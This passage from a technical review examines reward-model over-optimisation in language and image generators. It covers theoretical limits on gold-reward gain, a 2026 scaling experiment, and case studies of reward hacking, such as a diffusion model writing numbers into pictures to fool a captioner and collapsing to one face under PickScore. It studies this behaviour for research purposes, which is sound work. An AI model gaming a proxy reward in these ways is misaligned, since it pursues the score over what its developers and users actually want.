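Aouad and colleagues start from a simple selection problem. The gold rewards of a pool of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner sees the results of $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and then chooses an answer. Each answer is available with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average reward is 0, and the learner's policy may move at most $K$ nats of KL divergence away from it. The problem is to find how much gold reward the learner can gain on average.

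The first limit comes from the KL budget. For any quantity $f$, a standard inequality relates its average under the new policy $\pi$ to the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}\left[e^{f}\right]$$

In other words, a policy can't make rare outcomes common without spending KL divergence. Now let $f = tR$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Under the starting policy $R$ is normal, which makes the last term at most $t^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

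$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can choose $t = \sqrt{2K}$, which makes the right-hand side smallest. The limit is then $\sqrt{2K}$.

Best-of-1,000 uses about 5.9 nats, for which the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. The best of 1,000 independent normal draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting by gold reward would get close to the limit.

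The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The learner knows nothing about the others, whose expected reward is still 0. It therefore can't do better than take the best available answer among those it has seen, or an unseen one if all of those are below average. Let $Z$ be the reward of that best seen answer, or 0 if it is negative. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{tR_i}$ over the available seen answers, and averaging gives

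$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms (with Jensen's inequality, which says that $t$ times the average of $Z$ is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side) leads to the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. Both limits apply at once, so

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second argument does not depend on the labels. The limit comes from the number of answers the learner has seen, so it would hold even if each comparison revealed both gold rewards exactly.

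To show that the upper limit is informative, Aouad and colleagues describe a strategy that comes near it. The strategy compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. It then draws a random subset of about $e^K$ of the ranked answers and chooses the highest. This stays within the KL budget, and its gain also grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, $K$ or $\log M$.

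If the labels are noisy, the strategy ranks each answer by the fraction of comparisons it won. With more answers, each one is compared with more others, so the noise averages out.

The strategy still falls short of the limit, reaching only about 71% of it when data is the bottleneck and $M$ is very large. This is because the strategy uses all its comparisons on $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, whereas the limit allows for $2M$, and the logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half the logarithm of $2M$. The theory therefore determines the shape of the curve, but determines its constant only to within that factor.

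### The 2026 experiment

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each. Pairing the answers gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

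They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, roughly a million answers in total. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n they tried, called the observed gold peak. Finding this peak requires the gold reward, so the results apply to a developer who stops optimising at exactly the right point.

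They repeated the measurement with a second method, exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 answers a weight proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. This approximates the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ without training a policy. DPO's derivation starts from the same best policy.

They then fitted the peak with $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ and three other formulas with two free coefficients. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peak that each fit accounts for, in four of the ten settings.

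| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact ones. The fits were looser with these labels, but the pattern still held.

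The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it distinguishes much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, but neither difference is statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

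The formulas using $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If we plot $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the curve stays within about 4% of its total rise from a straight line. If the two formulas agreed at both ends of this range, their predicted improvements over 600 comparisons would differ by only about 10% even at 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset here. The choice between them matters little for most practical purposes, but the results are weak evidence for the square root in particular.

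The fits also suggest that the 2022 threshold of 2,000 comparisons is not a general constant. Aouad and colleagues spaced their ten dataset sizes evenly in $\sqrt{\log M}$, which puts about three of them at or below 2,000. A sharp threshold there should have made a smooth curve fit poorly, but the fit for the smallest proxy was nearly perfect. Newer pretrained models may need fewer comparisons before they start to improve. Either way, an experiment on images would have to find its own threshold before fitting a trend.

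### What more comparisons are worth

Suppose the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55 and so multiply the gain by only about 1.4. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add about 9%.

| Comparisons | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{\log M}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 2.53 |
| 6,000 | 8.7 | 2.95 |
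| 60,000 | 11.0 | 3.32 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 3.55 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 3.86 |

The measured gains need not follow these ratios, because the fitted formula has an intercept $a$, which the theory doesn't supply. If $a$ were $-2b$, for example, the gain would nearly triple between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The law therefore implies that gains grow slowly in the long run, but predicting the gain on a particular dataset requires fitting $a$ and $b$ to it. Of the four claims at the start, the law is a candidate for claim 2 (the same formula on every dataset), and it would need a rule for the coefficients before it could support claim 4.

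The theory also suggests that the KL budget should grow with $\log M$. If $K$ is well below $\log M$, the comparisons contain information that the policy hasn't used, while if $K$ is well above it, no information is left for further optimisation to use.

Under the upper limit, ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means ten times as many samples. Under the strategy that compares every pair, they allow half as many additional nats, which means about three times as many samples. A developer who found that n = 200 worked best with 10,000 comparisons might try values between 600 and 2,000 with 100,000 comparisons.

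This rule has less support than the law itself, because the ten fits describe the height of the peak and the rule is about its location. It would be useful to know whether the best n grows this way.

### How far the law reaches

The most important limitation is that the number of prompts changed along with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the 600-comparison dataset covers two prompts and the 300,000-comparison dataset covers a thousand. *Does RLHF Scale?* reports that both the volume and the diversity of data improve reward models, so some of the gain credited to $M$ may come from the wider range of prompts. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on ten prompts might well produce a different curve.

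The number of training steps changed along with the amount of data. Each proxy made one pass through its data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the smallest dataset had one update and the one with the largest had 500. Gao and colleagues ruled out the number of steps as the explanation for their threshold by repeating the data, and a similar check would help here. The ten models also appear to be checkpoints from a single training run. If so, the points on the curve aren't independent, and a high $R^2$ is less impressive than it would be for ten separate runs.

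The theory and the experiment also differ in whether comparing two answers can teach the learner about a third. In the theory it can't, because the rewards of different answers are independent. The test prompts were all new, and none of their answers had appeared in a comparison, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain on them. The proxies did produce gains, because neural networks generalise from one answer to another. Treating the theory's "answers" as broad types of answer could rescue the analogy, but then it isn't clear what $M$ should count. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the formula than for the explanation.

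The theory doesn't explain over-optimisation either. It assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. When a policy optimises such a proxy, the average proxy and gold rewards stay equal. The gold reward would level off at the limit set by the data, whereas actual gold curves fall. The theory bounds the peak gold reward, but predicting the decline after it still requires fitted formulas such as those of 2022.

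This experiment used best-of-n and tilting, which select from answers the starting policy had already written and do not train a policy. With 8,192 answers, neither method can exceed 9 nats of KL divergence. The law may be too optimistic for reinforcement learning, which can reach answers the starting policy would almost never produce.

The prompts came from one mixture, about a third of them on coding, and the gold reward was a model's score rather than a human judgement. However, the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met. Aouad and colleagues looked at the gold rewards for four test prompts, and all four distributions were not quite normal, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. A longer tail of good answers, or heavy-tailed errors in the proxy, would be a harder test.

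### Returns on other preference datasets

Experiments with other preference data suggest that the benefit of more data varies a good deal between datasets. These experiments measure how well reward models predict held-out choices, which is only indirect evidence about over-optimisation, but they cover a wider range of data, much of it labelled by people.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on comparisons made by crowdworkers. On the part of the data about helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

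$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, each doubling of the data adds about 1 percentage point. Multiplying the dataset by some factor raises accuracy about twice as much as multiplying the model size by the same factor.

The formula did not carry over to a second dataset. When Bai and colleagues trained the same range of models on the Reddit summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, the curves looked "quite different". Behaviour changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, which made simple predictions difficult. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters had generated the data. Both datasets consist of text and human choices and are more alike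 than MNIST and ImageNet, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply coefficients fitted on one dataset to another.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public preference datasets using models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the data helped most on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where the gain was 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller models did. This reverses the 2022 pattern, in which larger proxies generally improved faster, although the two experiments measured different things.

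On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on tasks outside their training data, training on more comparisons often didn't help and sometimes made results worse. SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every sample size, and 10,000 of its examples did better than 140,000 from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. When the comparisons don't match the task, $M$ alone is a poor guide to the proxy's quality.

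Shen and colleagues also flipped labels at random. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy. Their scores moved closer together, which brought the predicted preference probabilities closer to 50%, but the order of the scores usually stayed the same. Best-of-n depends only on that order, which may help explain why the trend Aouad and colleagues found held with noisy labels.

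The largest experiment is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, who trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as the labels. They found three different patterns on three kinds of test:

- On answers with planted flaws, such as factual errors or well-written text that misses the question, the loss fell as a power law with more data for every model size.
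- On questions with a checkable correct answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones.
- On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear trend.

The improvement at detecting planted flaws is encouraging, because a policy that over-optimises often produces answers that look good but are wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may have such weaknesses because they are trained on too little data. Scores on subjective tests showed no trend, so more data may not help in image experiments whose gold reward represents taste. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend partly to style, since their models became more neutral about length and formatting as training continued, while some of the tests rewarded particular styles.

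Their largest model's training loss also dropped sharply after about 12.6 million comparisons, following a long, gradual decline. Someone who fitted a smooth curve to the first 12 million would not have predicted this drop.

### Collecting comparisons in rounds

All these datasets are fixed in advance, and a policy soon moves away from the answers they cover. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores, as an optimised policy's answers tend to. Developers therefore often collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model and continue optimising against it.

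Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies for this procedure. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances $d$ covered in each round add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the total gold reward is

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

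Over the same distance, the policy gains $\beta d \log k$ more from $k$ rounds than from a single round. At the best stopping point, the gain from $k$ rounds is $k$ times the gain from one. Even if every round needed as many comparisons as the first, the gain would grow much faster with added data than it does when a single dataset is enlarged.

These assumptions can't hold for many rounds. With the invented coefficients used earlier ($\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$), gold reward peaks at 1.79 standard deviations after one round and would reach 7.2 after four. If gold rewards are roughly normal, fewer than one in a trillion of the starting policy's answers are that good. Gao and colleagues note that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they did not test it. Aouad and colleagues leave comparisons that depend on earlier results to future work, so it isn't known how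 much of this advantage would remain in practice.

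## What has been measured on images?

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats the same over-optimisation experiment on image datasets of rising difficulty, such as MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Such a study would train reward models of several sizes on each dataset, optimise a generator against them and compare the gold peaks. The available evidence from images is indirect, coming from a few experiments on MNIST and a larger number on text-to-image generators, and these experiments differ in much more than the dataset.

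### The same search on MNIST and ImageNet

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) comes closest to a direct comparison, though it predates modern reward models. The paper reports the same kind of image search against two classifiers, one trained on MNIST and the other on ImageNet. The search tried to raise the classifier's confidence that an image belonged to a given class. A classifier isn't a reward model, but its confidence can stand in for the proxy reward, and human recognition for the true reward.

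They used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class. The algorithm repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and scores the result with the classifier. The changed image replaces the current best image for any class in which it scores higher.

Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. With the direct encoding, the algorithm starts from random noise and changes individual pixels. With the indirect encoding, a small network calculates each pixel's colour from its position, so the images tend to contain symmetry and repeated patterns. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures, so the search could in principle have found recognisable pictures too.

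| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images evolved for MNIST looked nothing like handwritten digits. With the direct encoding, every run reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in under 50 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

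The apparent effect of the dataset depends a lot on the optimiser. The direct encoding results alone suggest that a score learned from a harder dataset is much harder to exploit. The indirect encoding removes most of this difference, since the 88% confidence it reached is close to the classifier's confidence on natural images. The ImageNet classifier evidently had plenty of errors to exploit, but random changes to single pixels rarely found them.

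The two searches also differed in other ways. An ImageNet picture here has 196,608 numbers, about 250 times as many as an MNIST digit. The researchers averaged the ImageNet classifier's confidence over ten crops of each picture, which probably makes pixel noise less effective. The confidences for all classes must add up to 100%, so if a picture resembles one small dog breed, any confidence the classifier assigns to other small breeds lowers its confidence in that one.

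This competition is one of two explanations that Nguyen and colleagues offer for why images evolved for ImageNet's dog and cat classes got unusually low confidence. The other is that ImageNet contains so many dogs and cats that the classifier overfits them less. If reduced overfitting is the reason, more data makes a score harder to exploit, whereas if competition is the reason, the low confidence is only a by-product of having many similar classes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't vary the amount of data or the number of classes within a dataset.

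Some images that fooled one network also fooled another trained on the same data, even when their architectures differed. A gold model could share a proxy's errors in the same way.

Retraining did not solve the problem on MNIST either. The researchers added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, but they still found new ones after many rounds of retraining. This is a reason to be cautious about the large gains that Gao and colleagues derived for collecting preference data in rounds.

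None of these results gives us a gold curve. The direct search began with noise and ended with images that were still unrecognisable. There was no initial improvement, so there is no gold peak to compare between MNIST and ImageNet.

### Maximising ink on MNIST

Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, set an MNIST task that is closer to optimising against a reward model. The goal was to produce the thickest handwritten digit that is still recognisable. The score was the number of pixels brighter than some threshold, and the average digit in the dataset scores 149.0. They trained a small network to predict this score from an image, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random digit to raise the prediction.

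The resulting images had high scores but were no longer digits, because the optimisation had turned on pixels outside the strokes.

The learned score wasn't badly wrong in this apparent case of over-optimisation on MNIST. The images did contain many bright pixels, and a completely white 28 × 28 image would get the maximum score of 784. But the score leaves out the requirement that the image be a digit. If Kumar and Levine had used the pixel count as their gold reward, proxy and gold would have risen together and they would have found no over-optimisation. Repeat experiments of this kind need a gold reward that falls when an image stops being a digit, and the position of the gold peak will depend on how steeply that reward falls.

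Their own method, a model inversion network, instead takes a score as input and generates an image that should have that score. It learns from real digits, so its outputs tend to stay recognisable, and they still scored 237.6 on average when the researchers specified which digit to draw.

Kumar and Levine also applied this method to photographs of faces, to generate the youngest face possible. Thirteen volunteers judged the results by picking the older of two faces. When the training data contained only people over 15, the generated faces looked 13.6 years old on average, younger than anyone in the data. With people over 25, the average was 26.2, although the youngest face looked 23.9. Kumar and Levine show the failure of direct optimisation only on MNIST, so we don't know whether it would happen sooner on faces than on MNIST, or later.

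A side experiment in the same paper tests one method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The task was to label images rather than optimise them, using records of whether earlier labels were right, but the results illustrate how an easy dataset can hide an effect. When 49% of the recorded labels were right, giving more weight to high-scoring examples raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.0% to 92.2% but left accuracy on MNIST at 95.0%. When the recorded labels were random, the weighting raised accuracy on both datasets, by 2.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on MNIST.

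### Failures of text-to-image generators

Most of the other evidence comes from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce a picture matching the prompt. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treated each step as a decision and used a method similar to PPO to make high-reward sequences of steps more likely. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model, with 50 steps per picture.

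Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to measure how far training has moved the generator. If training shifts the mean of step $t$ by $\Delta\mu_t$ and the standard deviation of that step is $s_t$, the KL divergence over the whole sequence is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sequence}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\|\Delta\mu_t\|^2}{2 s_t^2}\right]$$

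The KL divergence between finished pictures can't be larger than the KL divergence between the sequences that led to them, because a finished picture contains less information than its sequence. Researchers could therefore plot gold reward against this upper bound, but the published curves from these image experiments use reward queries or training steps instead.

Black and colleagues describe two clear failures. In one task, the reward was the picture's file size after JPEG compression, with the resolution fixed at 512 × 512. The generator learned to add fine noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses badly, until the pictures were nothing but noise. File size is not a learned score, and the generator really did maximise it, although people often cite this result as an example of over-optimisation. Like the ink reward on MNIST, file size leaves out most of what makes a picture good.

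The other failure did involve a learned scorer. For prompts that asked for a specific number of animals, LLaVA (an open model that answers questions about pictures) described each picture, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt. The generator started writing the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One example has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

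This is an example of extremal Goodhart, since captions of that kind are rare in ordinary pictures. The mistake also depends on the scorer being able to read. A reward model trained only on MNIST, which contains no words, couldn't make it. Some ways of exploiting a reward model may therefore appear only once the model is capable enough, and experiments on a simple dataset would miss them.

Black and colleagues left a study of over-optimisation to future work, but one of their experiments comes close to measuring it. They trained an image generator on ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, and also scored its images with the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings. For one of the four prompts they used, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, or about 100 rounds of training. They found the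 over-optimisation neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

The aesthetic score is a doubtful gold reward for this prompt because it measures attractiveness rather than whether the picture contains four wolves. A picture with the right number of wolves could still be less attractive. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that each of the usual image rewards covers only one aspect of quality, such as beauty or agreement with the prompt. Using one to check another can make a trade-off between two real goals look like over-optimisation.

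The sample pictures in such papers can also give too favourable an impression. For each method, Black and colleagues looked for the last version of the model before it began to deteriorate and took their examples from it. They had to look at the pictures to find it, so in effect they stopped at the gold peak by eye.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) used a more systematic design with the same generator. It compared training on three learned scorers (the LAION predictor and two human preference models, PickScore and HPSv2) and held out ImageReward to check whether improvements carried over. This is a reasonable way to separate the effect of the proxy from that of the generator. However, the paper didn't study the effect of the number of training comparisons or the size of the scorers, so it doesn't give a scaling trend.

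### Proxy and gold scores side by side

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, report fuller numbers. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and another generator, FLUX.1-dev, on up to three proxies:

- GenEval, a set of rules that check the number, colour and position of objects in the picture
- a text-rendering score, for whether the picture contains the requested words
- PickScore

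The gold reward is the average of three learned scores, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by its value for the generator before training. A gold score of 1.00 therefore means no change. The table gives the gold score after training with a standard algorithm and with the paper's modified one, which reached almost the same proxy scores.

| Generator | Proxy | Steps | Proxy score, standard algorithm | Gold, standard | Gold, modified |
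|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | 1,860 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | text rendering | 480 | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PickScore | 1,020 | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 1,260 | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | text rendering | 540 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With the standard algorithm, the gold score fell when the proxy was GenEval or text rendering but rose when it was PickScore. PickScore is the only one of the three that is a reward model in the usual sense, trained on human preferences. On a literal reading of the table, the generator over-optimised the other two proxies but not PickScore.

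The pictures contradict this. After training on PickScore, Stable Diffusion drew nearly the same face whatever random noise it started from, and its human figures had distorted proportions. The three gold scorers did not detect these flaws, probably in part because they resemble PickScore. They also rate one picture at a time, so even a perfectly accurate scorer could not detect that a hundred pictures share a face. An experiment on MNIST could miss the same lack of variety if the generator learned to draw one perfect seven repeatedly.

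The percentage falls are also hard to interpret because they depend on where each scorer's zero lies. In the GenEval run with Stable Diffusion, ImageReward went from 1.06 to 0.85, a fall of 20%. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would make this a fall of 10% and raise the overall gold score from 0.84 to about 0.87. The 0.84 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a figure from another dataset. The direction of the change is still reliable, and human evaluators who compared 100 pairs of pictures per task also preferred the modified algorithm for GenEval and text rendering.

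Both standard algorithms are versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several pictures for a prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Like PPO, GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a step. Wang and colleagues found that, in training with one of these versions, the limit never took effect for steps that the algorithm was making more likely. Their modified algorithm fixes this by rescaling the probability ratios, and it also evens out the size of the updates across the denoising steps.

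They trace the fault to the ratio $\rho_t$ between a step's new and old probability, whose logarithm is negative on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \rho_t] = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu_t\|^2}{2 s_t^2}$$

For any policy, this average is minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, so it is negative for text too. Wang and colleagues therefore can't be quite right to present the negative average as a difference between diffusion and language models. Diffusion may differ in how unevenly the ratios vary between steps, since $s_t$ changes as the noise is removed.

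Whatever the exact cause, the update rule made a large difference. In the text-rendering task, the same generator with the same proxy lost 12% of its gold score under one algorithm and 1% under the other. If someone used one algorithm for MNIST and another for ImageNet, they could easily see a gap this large and mistake it for an effect of the dataset.

### Larger reward models for images and video

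Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on reward model size in *RewardDance*. They trained reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters for ByteDance's image and video generators. Each reward model judges whether a new picture is better than a reference picture, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". Human evaluators then scored how well the trained generators followed 240 prompts, out of 100.

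| Reward model size | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Reward model accuracy on unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 | 69.1% |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 | 69.6% |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 | 71.9% |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 | 71.9% |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.9% |

Larger reward models helped both generators, as they do in language. In video too, the trained generator's lead over the original (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) rose from 28 percentage points with the smallest reward model to 49 with the largest.

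However, the benefit of a larger reward model differed a lot between the two generators. Going from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 2.9 points for FLUX and 9.9 for Seedream, or 0.6 and 2.1 points per doubling. A ceiling on the scale doesn't explain the gap, because FLUX started lower and had more room to improve. Given a more than threefold difference between two generators on the same prompts, there isn't much reason to expect the benefit to be equal on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

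Wu and colleagues also tested a smaller version of Seedream with about a fifth of the parameters. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the 26-billion-parameter one raised the smaller version's score by 1.8 points and the full version's by 3.2. In language, larger policies gained less from training against a fixed reward model. These results don't strictly conflict, because the language result is about the gain from training and the image result is about the extra gain from a larger reward model. Still, rules about policy size may not carry over from text to images.

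The reward model's design mattered as well as its size. Switching from a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a single picture, to one of the same size that compares the picture with a reference raised FLUX from 70.8 to 73.0. That is almost as much as FLUX gained when the reward model grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Seedream, the same switch added only 0.9 points.

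Larger reward models produced a better Seedream even without a clear gain in accuracy. On unfamiliar pairs, accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 8 billion parameters, yet Seedream improved by 2.1 points. On held-out pairs like those used in training, the 4-billion model was less accurate than the 2-billion one (65.4% against 69.4%) but produced a much better Seedream. This agrees with the evidence from short stories that a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict the quality of the policy it will produce. The results on unfamiliar pairs differ from those in SoliReward, where the largest video reward model did worse on unfamiliar videos than a smaller one.

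The paper's claim to have solved reward hacking has weaker support. Wu and colleagues judged hacking by how much the reward still varied late in training, taking low variation as a sign that the generator had settled on one kind of high-scoring picture. The variation almost disappeared with the reward models of 1 and 2 billion parameters but remained wide with the 26-billion-parameter model.

That is plausible, and it might catch problems like the repeated faces in the PickScore experiment. But the reward is a probability and can't go above 1, so its variation also shrinks if all the pictures are good. The reward models may also spread their scores differently for reasons unrelated to hacking. Measuring the human score at successive stages of training for each reward model would settle the question. The paper gives the human score only for the finished generators, so it can't show whether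 a larger reward model delayed the gold peak, raised it or both.

Newer reward models still have this problem. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example with HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 built on a vision-language model. Optimising for HPSv3 produced a picture that scored highly and looked attractive but broke specific instructions in the prompt. The paper addresses this by scoring each requirement separately, which makes it easier to see what the generator has neglected. The example is a single picture, so it shows that HPSv3 can fail but not how much optimisation that takes.

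None of these image studies fits a formula to gold reward as a function of KL divergence, reward model size or the amount of preference data. RewardDance comes closest, with five reward model sizes. There is also no image version of Aouad and colleagues' experiment, which varied the number of comparisons for language models. Generation time is probably part of the reason. Black and colleagues needed about 4 seconds to generate a picture on an A100, so the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues drew in their longest best-of-n experiment would take nearly three days for a single prompt.

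### How the image studies bear on the four claims

| Study | What varied | Who or what judged true quality | Relevant claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | dataset, image encoding | the researchers' own inspection | none directly |
| Kumar and Levine | optimisation method, task | inspection; volunteers for faces | 1, weakly |
| Black and colleagues | reward, prompt | inspection; a second scorer | 1 |
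| Wang and colleagues | proxy, generator, algorithm | three learned scorers; human evaluators | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | reward model size, generator | human evaluators | 3, indirectly |

Claim 1, that the gold reward rises and then falls on every dataset, has decent support for text-to-image generators, though the evidence is mostly for the fall. It is almost untested on simple datasets, because the MNIST experiments show bad final images but don't track quality during optimisation. RewardDance counts somewhat against claim 3, since the effect of reward model size wasn't consistent even between two generators. Claims 2 and 4 need fitted curves, so the image studies can't support or refute them.

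The published results can't all be combined into a single curve by converting them to KL divergence, because Nguyen and colleagues and Kumar and Levine adjusted individual MNIST images directly, which leaves no distribution of outputs to compare. The conversion might be possible for the diffusion models if the researchers released intermediate versions of those models.

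## Do the trends stay the same across language and control tasks?

On language tasks, the gold reward has repeatedly risen and then fallen when optimisation went far enough, and larger reward models have usually delayed the fall. The size of these effects varies with the task, the noise in the labels and the random seed. The trends are less regular on control tasks, such as steering cars or setting insulin doses, where the true reward has sometimes dropped suddenly as the policy grew.

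### The 2022 experiment with open models

Coste and colleagues used a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters as the policy, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The policy's task was to follow short written instructions, such as naming the nearest airport to Seattle. They trained the proxies on pairs of answers to up to 46,000 instructions, either with exact labels or with a quarter of the labels flipped.

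Under best-of-n, the decline depended on this label noise. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), slightly further than Aouad and colleagues did later. Over-optimisation was difficult to observe with exact labels, but with noisy labels the gold reward rose and then fell. The policy, instructions and gold model were the same in both cases. A test of claim 1 (that the gold reward rises and then falls on every dataset) could therefore have given opposite results on two versions of one dataset, perhaps only because the peak for exact labels lies beyond 12,500 samples.

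The fall was easier to see with PPO, and it got worse as training continued. Most of these runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150, which looks much larger than 8.4, but part of the gap comes from how Coste and colleagues estimated it. The KL divergence is the average of $L = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})$, but they averaged $L^2/2$. This estimate is less noisy and never negative, but it agrees with the KL divergence only when the policy has changed little. If they applied it to whole answers, a reading of 150 means that $L^2$ averages 300, so the true KL divergence is at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats. Gold peaks from different papers can't be compared without checking details like this.

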